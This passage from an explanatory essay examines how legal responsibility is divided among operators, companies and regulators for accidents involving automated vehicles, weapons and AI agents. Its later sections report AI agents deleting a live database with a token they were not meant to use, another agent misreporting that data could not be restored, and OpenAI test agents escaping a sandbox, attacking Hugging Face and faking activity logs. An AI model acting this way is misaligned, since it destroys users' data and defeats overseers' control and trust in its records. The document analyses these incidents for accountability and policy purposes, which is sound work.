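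### Would excusing operators make them careless?

If a driver can blame automation complacency for a crash, other drivers may have less reason to watch the road. Awad and colleagues raised a similar objection, suggesting that people might learn to drive so that the machine gets the blame, for example by not correcting a mistaken override. The drone experiment adds some support, since people who feel less responsible may also try less hard, though Faas and colleagues did not test that.

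The objection is strongest for deliberate acts. The threat of punishment can persuade someone to put a phone away, but it can do much less about the gradual loss of attention that Bainbridge described, because people do not choose it and often do not notice it. Punishing only the operator also weakens the company's incentive to prevent accidents, which it can usually do more about than the operator can. Uber could buy an attention alarm for every car, whereas Vasquez could not decide to have a colleague beside her.

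Safety researchers have proposed a "just culture", in which organisations punish recklessness but not honest mistakes. The psychologist James Reason, who set out the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), rejected a blanket amnesty because workers would not find it credible. He proposed asking whether the person knowingly broke a safety rule and, if so, whether the rule was workable. He also used a substitution test, considering whether someone with similar training and experience might have made the same mistake in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual will not prevent the next accident.

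In the Vincennes case, the substitution test supports Crowe's decision to oppose the censure of Golf Whiskey, because another officer with three jobs and colleagues he trusted might well have accepted their reports too. For Vasquez, the answer depends on what she was looking at on a phone, which is disputed. Just culture would allow Uber to discipline her for watching television, because the ban on phones was a workable rule, but not for reading messages that Uber required her to monitor. In either case, Uber would still have to ask why its supervisors had not noticed.

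The main practical argument for just culture is that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. In 2001 Denmark passed a law protecting air traffic controllers and pilots who reported incidents, except in cases such as gross negligence. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The increase is strong evidence that people became more willing to report, but it does not show whether flying became safer or controllers paid closer attention.

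This approach would have suited Uber or the Army better than it suits Tesla's customers. An employer can retrain an operator who reports nearly falling asleep, and change everyone else's shifts. A Tesla driver who looks up just in time has nobody to report the near miss to, and no reason to think anyone would act on a report. The manufacturer may be the only one able to learn from it, if the car recorded it.

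## Laws that assign responsibility before an accident

Juries, prosecutors and safety boards divide responsibility after an accident, but lawmakers can settle part of it beforehand by deciding who counts as the driver or what duties a company has to the person at the controls. Britain has a detailed scheme of this kind for cars, although most of it is not yet in force.

### A car that nobody has to watch

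Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a minister may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally in specified places and conditions. A car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no one is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that needs someone to watch it therefore does not qualify, however much of the driving it does. This is close to Bainbridge's 1983 recommendation, because the definition does not give a person the impossible job of monitoring the car.

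The minister must judge safety using a published statement of principles. The principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or on the phone.

Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", an organisation with general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the test. The entity must be of good repute and financial standing. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the minister can send the entity a compliance notice, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

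Some cars will drive themselves only part of the time and need a person who can take the wheel. The UK Parliament called this person the user-in-charge and gave them immunity from prosecution for offences arising from how the car drives. The immunity depends on what the car and the person have done.

| Situation | Can the user-in-charge be guilty of a driving offence? |
|---|---|
| The car is driving and has not asked for help | No |
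| The car has asked the user to take over, and the time allowed has not run out | No |
| The time has run out and the user has not taken over | Yes, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response |
| The user has taken over, and the offence results from something the car did earlier | No, if the user then drove as a careful and competent driver would |
| The user tampered with the car so that it would drive itself outside its authorised conditions | Yes |

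The immunity covers only the manner of driving, so a user-in-charge who is drunk can still commit an offence.

The request to take over is called a transition demand. The user must be able to perceive it, with particular regard to users with disabilities, and must have enough time to prepare and then take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally until then, give a further alert when the time runs out, and deal safely with a failure to respond. The user's immunity ends when the time is up, which encourages them to respond, but the Act does not create a separate offence of ignoring the demand.

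The car must therefore handle a hazard that appears suddenly. Under the British rules, an alert as late as the one in Uber's test car, which came a fifth of a second before impact, would not have shifted any responsibility to a user-in-charge.

Parliament did not specify how many seconds a driver should have to take over after a transition demand, the car's signal to resume control. One proposal in the Department for Transport's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, is a minimum interval, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*. Under a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, the driver generally has at least ten seconds before the car begins an emergency stop of its own. A driver can put down a book and hold the steering wheel in that time, but may not be able to work out why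 the car issued the demand, which was the part of taking over that worried Bainbridge.

The user-in-charge may also have trouble proving that the immunity applies. A defendant who relies on it must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time had not run out. The best proof will usually be in the car's data, which the company is likely to hold. But if the defence is that the car failed to cope with the lack of response, the defendant only has to produce enough evidence to raise the point, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

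If a car has no user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator, with general responsibility for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them. ("Operator" here means a licensed business or person, not someone sitting in the car.)

### Punishing concealment

Parliament also made it a crime for these companies to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information they must provide. If the missing information would have disclosed a heightened risk of a type of incident, and an incident of that type then kills or seriously injures someone, the maximum sentence is 14 years. Senior managers who consent to or connive in the basic offence are also guilty of it.

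These offences punish companies for hiding a danger, so a company that openly reports a bad design does not commit them. If Uber had told a British regulator that its software suppressed braking for a second, the regulator could have refused to authorise the car, but the disclosure would not have been an offence.

A company may also have to nominate an individual responsible for its safety information. If the company commits the offence, so does that person, unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. This could give a senior engineer a strong reason to refuse to sign a misleading report. But if companies nominate compliance staff who have little say over the engineering, the Act could create a moral crumple zone inside the company.

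### Vasquez and the Tesla drivers under British rules

Neither Rafaela Vasquez nor any of the Tesla drivers in the NTSB's reports would have had immunity in Britain, because the law would have treated them as ordinary drivers. Uber required Vasquez to monitor the road and intervene, so her car was not travelling autonomously in the legal sense, and its software could not have passed the safety test. Tesla designed Autopilot for a driver who watches the road throughout.

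Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, in cars driven by software. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the companies licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, like minicabs. A licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. Responsibility is arranged much as it was in Tempe, with a paid employee or contractor who supervises the software and seldom has to intervene.

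The Act protects people who have been told they may stop watching, but not those who must supervise the system. This distinction is defensible because a supervised system may be unsafe without its supervisor, and immunity would remove one reason to pay attention. But it also gives manufacturers a reason to call their products driver assistance, because they then avoid becoming self-driving entities while their customers remain liable for what the products do.

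Parliament limited this tactic by restricting advertising. According to the law firm Weightmans, Section 79 makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people into thinking it can drive itself when it is not authorised to do so. The government has also proposed a list of protected terms, which includes "self-driving", "driverless" and "automated driving". Such a list would rule out Tesla's name "Full Self-Driving". "Autopilot" is not on the list, although the general offence might still apply to it.

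### Investigators who report to the minister

The Act requires the minister to appoint inspectors of automated vehicle incidents, whose job resembles the NTSB's. They investigate what caused an incident but may not determine blame or liability. They can demand information, obtain warrants to search premises, and require the police to let them interview a witness first, even one whom the police suspect of a crime. A witness who speaks to a no-blame inspector before a detective may be more candid, though the details depend on regulations that will also determine whether courts can use the inspectors' reports. Congress has barred the use of the NTSB's reports in civil damages suits.

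Parliament allowed an inspector's report to include findings "from which blame or liability could be inferred", provided the report gives no opinion on blame. Readers can also infer blame from the NTSB's statements of probable cause, whether or not the Board wants them to.

The minister who authorises the cars will also appoint the inspectors, who will be civil servants. The NTSB could name NHTSA in its Delray Beach statement partly because the NTSB is separate from the regulator. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* promises an "independent" investigation capability, but the Act does not put the inspectors in a separate agency. Their powers also cover only incidents that involve authorised cars. A crash in a test vehicle like Uber's, or in a Tesla on Autopilot, would normally fall outside their remit, although it has been hardest to separate the operator's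 part from the machine's in these crashes.

### What is in force in late 2026

Only part of the scheme is operating so far. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. They allow trials with nobody in the driver's seat, but Popa found in September that no company had completed the first stage of an application in London. By October no fully driverless passenger service had launched in Europe, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets.

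The minister cannot authorise any car as self-driving until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. Lightwood (2026) opened a consultation on a draft on 17 June in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), the consultation ran until September and the government expects the full framework by late 2027. Nobody in Britain has yet been able to rely on the user-in-charge's immunity, and no court has tested it.

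### Who gets the ticket in the United States

American states draw a similar line between supervised and driverless cars. California's vehicle code doesn't count a car as autonomous if it needs a human's active control or monitoring. A Tesla on Autopilot is therefore legally an ordinary car, and the person in the driver's seat is responsible if it runs a red light, as Kevin Aziz Riad was. That person is still the driver even if they had too little time to react or misunderstood the system, though either fact may help in mitigation or in a lawsuit against the manufacturer.

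Driverless cars created a more basic problem, because traffic police write tickets to drivers. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and had nobody to cite. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has let officers send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice carries no fine, but it also goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit. Texas took a different approach in 2017 by making the owner of the automated driving system the "operator" under traffic law. That rule is easy to apply to a robotaxi company, but it is less clear who owns the system in a privately bought car.

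Arizona had such a rule when Herzberg died. Before testing empty cars, companies had to file a statement acknowledging that police could cite them for the cars' traffic violations. Uber was exempt because it kept an operator, Vasquez, in the driver's seat. If it had sent the same car out empty, the company would have been the obvious party to hold responsible for the car's driving. Keeping an operator made the test safer, at least in principle, but it also meant that another person could be blamed.

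### What Europe requires for the person overseeing an AI

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. It regulates the conditions in which a person supervises an AI system and leaves liability for accidents to other laws. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

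- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 then requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Regulators can fine a developer or deployer that breaks these rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

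Neither article would apply directly to any of the four cases examined earlier, because the Act exempts military systems and leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. The Commission must, however, take requirements such as Article 14 into account when it writes new rules for cars. The duties are still a useful standard for judging the road cases.

Vasquez had training and the authority to brake, but it is much more doubtful that she had the "necessary support" Article 26 requires, since Uber had taken away her colleague and given her both jobs. A regulator could have raised this before anyone died, which is the main attraction of such a duty. Tesla's customers would have had less protection, because someone who uses an AI system for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. No employer or other organisation would have had a duty under Article 26 to train and support them,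 so they would have depended entirely on what Tesla had built.

The AI Act's articles do not specify how much time an overseer must have. A hospital using a high-risk system could give its radiologists training and full authority to overrule the software, yet allow them only three minutes per scan. A regulator might treat adequate time as part of the necessary support, but the text does not explicitly require it. Unless that interpretation is accepted, much of the legal risk stays with the radiologist, because the Act gives overseers no immunity like that of a user-in-charge under British law.

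Some scholars think oversight duties can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a technology-policy researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. He argued that the human's presence then makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts accountability from the agencies and companies behind it to the frontline staff who use it. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what that human is for, and that someone who is there to correct errors needs different conditions from someone who is there to take responsibility.

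Articles 14 and 26 address part of this criticism because they put duties on organisations as well as on the overseer. However, listing the abilities an overseer needs does not show that any overseer has them. Green wanted agencies to show that the proposed oversight works in practice before they use an algorithm. Such a test would have revealed fairly quickly that Uber's oversight was failing, since the company's own cabin recordings showed operators looking at their phones.

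Companies have complained mostly about cost and uncertainty, and they have won more time. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing late technical standards and "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the December 2027 date covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain both articles.

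The amendments also weakened a general duty on training, so that companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, but only to take measures to support that understanding. Another change narrows the definition of a safety component. A system that its developer intends solely for user assistance, automation or convenience does not perform a "safety function". As with the label "driver assistance", the developer's description of a product may help determine which duties apply.

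### Software as a defective product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with compensation. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Cars already on the road by then stay under the 1985 rules.

The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a car or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. The injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by its own later update or by its failure to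 supply an update needed for safety. Before 2024 it was often unclear how far European product law applied to cars whose behaviour could change with a software update.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them in two ways. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective if:

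- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Another presumption covers complex technology. The court must presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would have excessive difficulty proving it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

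For a crash like Benavides's, disclosure would matter more than the presumption about malfunctions, because Autopilot had not obviously malfunctioned. Her family would have argued that Autopilot's design was unsafe because drivers can be expected to look away, and they would have needed data that even the NTSB could not read without Tesla's help.

The larger difference is that, under the directive, a company cannot reduce what it owes an injured person because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. If a European court found Autopilot defective, Tesla would have to pay all of the victims' compensation, whereas the Florida jury's percentages left it with a third. Tesla might then try to recover some of the money from the driver under national law, but it would bear the risk that the driver couldn't pay. The victim's own fault can still reduce the award, so Uber's lawyers could have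 cited Herzberg's unsafe crossing to lower the payment, but not Vasquez's phone use.

Industry groups objected during the negotiations that the presumptions came close to reversing the burden of proof, and that disclosure orders would expose trade secrets. The first objection has some merit for machine-learning systems, since "excessive difficulty" could describe nearly every case involving them. But the claimant must still show that a defect is likely, and the company can usually explain its own software far better than a bereaved family can.

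### "Appropriate" judgment over weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". American officials told United Nations talks in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. They also said that human judgment does not require manual control, because a commander can exercise it in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

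That reading is more realistic about fast weapons than the "positive human control" that Hawley complained about, since it does not imply that a soldier can assess every shot. It is also easier to satisfy. Commanders in 2003 decided where to put the Patriot batteries and when to run them in automatic mode, so one could argue that they exercised judgment over the missile that killed Nathan White, although nobody meant to fire at him.

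The directive also requires developers to test weapons in realistic conditions and to build controls that trained operators can readily understand and that show clearly what the system is doing. Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the forces field it. But the directive exempts from this review supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, which describes much of what Patriot and Aegis do. The forces can therefore field the weapons that give operators the least time without a review in which a senior official might ask whether that time is enough.

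The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the laws of war. It also gives duties to the officials who develop and test them, but sets out no penalty if a confusing display leads to a wrongful shootdown. The commander and operator are easier to identify afterwards. An Army board, for example, recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. A clearer control panel might have reminded him that the batteries were in automatic mode, but it would still have shown him a missile if Hawley is right about the radar interference.

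## Accountability when AI agents cause harm

Aegis, Patriot and Autopilot each had a fairly narrow job, and their makers could specify how to do it properly. A general-purpose AI agent takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out through other software, for example by writing and running programs, changing files, sending messages and using any account it has access to. Its developer trains it on examples and practice tasks instead of writing a rule for each situation, so investigators have no complete specification to compare its actions with. They can check whether it broke an instruction, but a finding that it "performed as designed", which settled little even for Aegis, may have no clear meaning for an agent.

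Agents also tend to involve more organisations than Uber's self-driving system did. Uber built and tested that system and employed the person supervising it. With an agent, one firm often trains the model, another builds a product around it and a third uses the product. The operator may be an employee or customer who approves steps written in a programming language they cannot read.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

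On 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*), Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. A single command wiped the data and the backups stored with it, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

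The agent had been working on a routine problem in staging, a copy of the system that programmers use for tests. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that he would never have stored it there if he had known it could delete live data. The agent used the token to send a deletion command to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database.

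Railway confirmed the main steps in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Deleting the same storage through Railway's website would have allowed 48 hours to undo it, but the API, the interface for other programs, deleted it immediately. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab conceded that the company had not made that choice obvious.

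The accident had many but-for causes, and different organisations controlled them:

- Anthropic and Cursor could have built an agent that stopped to ask before deleting anything.
- Railway could have delayed the deletion, asked for confirmation or explained what the token allowed.
- PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and a recent backup somewhere else.

Railway's interface worked as designed, since it handled the command like one from any other program. The design was inadequate, and Railway soon changed it to delay every deletion, including deletions of backups, by 48 hours.

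The agent's share of the blame is harder to assess. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent later produced a message saying it had broken its own rules by guessing instead of checking and by running a destructive command nobody had requested. Abdelwahab remarked that a "next word predictor" will do what a next word predictor does. That may be true, but the same reasoning would excuse anything an agent did.

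The agent's confession is also weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model generates such an explanation afterwards, and it may not describe what produced the command. Fogarty could compare his witnesses' memories with the Vincennes's data tapes, but the public evidence about PocketOS comes mainly from Crane and Railway, who both had reputations to protect.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an early entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". An AI wrote the entry, which does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry reports significant data loss, but Railway later recovered the data. Crane put more weight on the systems around the agent. This emphasis is more useful because it points to things people can change, but it also draws attention away from how his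 own company stored the token, which The Daily WTF, a website about programming blunders, criticised.

Nobody at PocketOS had a chance to stop the deletion. The company had real control only earlier, when it decided which files and tokens the agent could reach, and at the time it didn't know what the token could do.

### Approving steps that are hard to check

Many agents can ask for permission before a risky step. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of such requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate does not show that users were careless. But frequent harmless requests make it harder to review them well, because people are poor at spotting a hazard that seldom appears.

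Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some had probably stopped approving each action and instead watched for problems. The figures do not measure how many harmful steps either group caught.

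*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), an experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues, found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant was much weaker than current agents, so the size of the effect may have changed. Still, the study shows that people with the final say over a machine's work can miss its faults.

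An operator may also depend on the agent to learn what it has done. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then wrongly told him he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company separated test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Both changes protect a user who fails to notice a mistake.

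### Air Canada's chatbot and legal personhood

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could claim the discount after travelling, which contradicted another page on the site. When Air Canada refused to pay, he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, as Sookman (2024) explains. The tribunal also found it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of the site against another, and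 awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, according to Mondaq.

The ruling does not bind other courts. The airline apparently offered no evidence about who had designed the chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer, as a court might in a case like PocketOS. But the tribunal did decide that a deployer cannot avoid liability by expecting the public to catch its machine's mistakes.

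California has since written a similar principle into law. Under a 2025 statute, AB 316, a company that develops, modifies or uses an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation or show that someone else was at fault.

The opposite approach would be to make an AI a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider an "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. Refusing personhood helps with a problem in the Tesla reports, where the NTSB could name "the Tesla Autopilot system" as a cause without naming the company that designed it. If the AI were a legal person with little money, such wording would matter much more, because the victim might have nobody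 else to sue.

The best argument for legal personhood is that an AI that could own property and carry insurance could compensate victims of accidents in which no human was careless. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that rights to own property and make contracts would give advanced AIs a reason to cooperate with people. But lawmakers could provide for compensation without personhood by making developers or deployers buy the insurance.

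### An investigation on the company's terms

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had asked them to do hacking tasks in an isolated environment and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents found a flaw in the only service that connected this environment to the outside, reached the internet and looked for the test's answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

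*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. Another team found related activity on 27 June, and an outage on the board set off a security incident on 5 July. The attack followed on 11 July, and OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening. Uber similarly had recordings of inattentive operators that its supervisors rarely watched.

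OpenAI invited two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They had six days to examine more than a thousand transcripts and over a million message-board entries. Even if all three had spent eight hours a day only reading entries, they would have had about half a second for each. They relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity, and they had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents.

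OpenAI also limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and Mission Local reported that they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but not any organisational failures behind it. The NTSB decides for itself what to investigate, and much of its report on Uber covered such failures.

In September 2026, experts called for a new federal investigative agency (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). Members of both parties have since proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). Such a body could provide the independence that the Vincennes inquiry lacked. Its legal powers and protections would matter, because an earlier Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members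 in January 2025 while they were investigating a major hack.

The companies' most obvious objection is trade secrecy, since investigators might need access to an unreleased model. The NTSB already handles confidential designs, though a copied model would be worth more to a thief than a description of a braking system. Lack of expertise may be the harder problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She was discussing audits of future risk. Reconstructing a past event is easier if the records are good, but investigators may also lack settled methods for explaining why a model acted as it did.

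### Incident reports and preserved records

A warning about false missile tracks in Jordan never reached the Patriot units in Kuwait. Mandatory reports could spread such warnings. The main reporting laws differ in whom they cover and how quickly they require a report.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Rules defining most high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 or later |
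| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Enacted; due to take effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws would clearly have covered the PocketOS incident, where the harm was an outage at a small business. The EU also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, but it defines "serious" in terms of harms such as death, property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure.

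California's law, SB 53, did not produce a report on the Hugging Face attack either. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The law mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm. It also covers models that deceive their developer to evade monitoring, except in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The outside researchers later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, the state could argue that the exception does not apply to the faked logs, but it would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

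Anthropic supported SB 53 while saying it would prefer a federal law. OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed SB 53 and called for a national policy, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The strongest objection to mandatory reports is that they may discourage people inside a company from looking for problems, because a written finding starts the countdown to the reporting deadline and may later help a plaintiff. Denmark's experience with air traffic controllers suggests that protecting people who report honestly can greatly increase reporting. California keeps the reports out of public view, and its published summaries must leave out trade secrets, according to Counsel Stack. That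 may reassure companies, but it makes it harder for outsiders to learn from an incident.

Reports are of limited use without the underlying records, which the investigators of Nathan White's death did not have. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to preserve records, including model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Rep. Lieu's office lists ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the bill's supporters.

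Storing every version of a model and every action of its agents would be expensive and would create a valuable target for thieves. The records would also contain users' private information. A narrower rule could require short-term storage of everything and longer storage once someone reports an incident. The faked logs at OpenAI are a reason to also require that agents be unable to alter the records.

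### Making developers pay for unintended actions

The SAFE AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which is also not law, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

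If courts ask whether an action was unintended, they do not have to search for a malfunction, a search that helped Tesla win its first two jury trials. This test fits the Hugging Face case well because OpenAI wanted its models to hack but not to attack another company. It fits the PocketOS case less well because PocketOS chose to use the agent. A court might therefore not consider the company a third party, although its car-rental customers probably would be third parties.

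European law leaves similar gaps. The revised Product Liability Directive lets only individuals claim compensation and does not cover data used for professional purposes, so it would not have helped PocketOS. The Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal in 2025. Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, has argued for a new approach, and the debate now includes harm during testing, before a product is on sale (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist groups disagree about reviving AI liability rules.

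Opponents of developer liability can argue that it would make users less careful. A developer cannot see every token that a customer leaves in a file, and customers who expect compensation have less reason to keep backups. This objection is fairly weak if the law protects only third parties, because they did not set up the agent. If users can also claim, a court could reduce their awards in proportion to their fault. That would give both developers and users some reason to take care, but it would also lead to the same arguments over percentages of fault as in *Benavides*.

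Making developers liable would address the imbalance in the Uber case, where prosecutors charged the operator and cleared the company, but only through damages, which a rich developer might treat as a cost of business.

### What operators can fairly be asked to do

Operators should keep some duties, because they often know things a developer does not, such as which database is live. Whether a duty is fair depends on whether the operator has the time, information, training and authority to carry it out.

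| Duty | When it is fair | Where the conditions were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the system can reach before it starts | The supplier explains each permission and offers narrower ones; the operator has learned how to choose | PocketOS's token |
| Follow a clear safety rule | The rule is workable and does not conflict with other duties | Uber's operator, if she was reading work messages |
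| Approve an irreversible step | Requests are few, show what will change and leave time to check; the operator can refuse without penalty | The Patriot command post, which had no independent way to check the target |
| Stop the system when it misbehaves | The warning comes early enough, the operator has practised, and the stop control works at once | Uber's alert, a fifth of a second before impact |
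| Report mistakes and near misses | Someone acts on the reports and does not punish honest errors | Tesla's customers, who had nobody to tell |

Employers should take on the first duty when employees have no say over an agent's permissions. An employee who must approve hundreds of steps an hour should not be held responsible for missing one, even if it appeared on screen, because the employer chose that pace and saves money by it.

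Organisations can also test whether supervision works before relying on it. An organisation could insert harmless but clearly wrong requests among an agent's real ones and count how many its reviewers reject. If reviewers miss most of these requests, the organisation should restrict the agent or make its actions reversible instead of telling reviewers to concentrate. The results would also give a court or investigator a realistic standard for judging an individual reviewer.

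By these standards, PocketOS was partly at fault for leaving a token where the agent could find it and for not keeping a recent backup elsewhere. Its share of the blame is smaller because Railway had not made the token's powers clear. Nobody at PocketOS was at fault for failing to stop the deletion, because it took nine seconds and nobody was asked to approve it.
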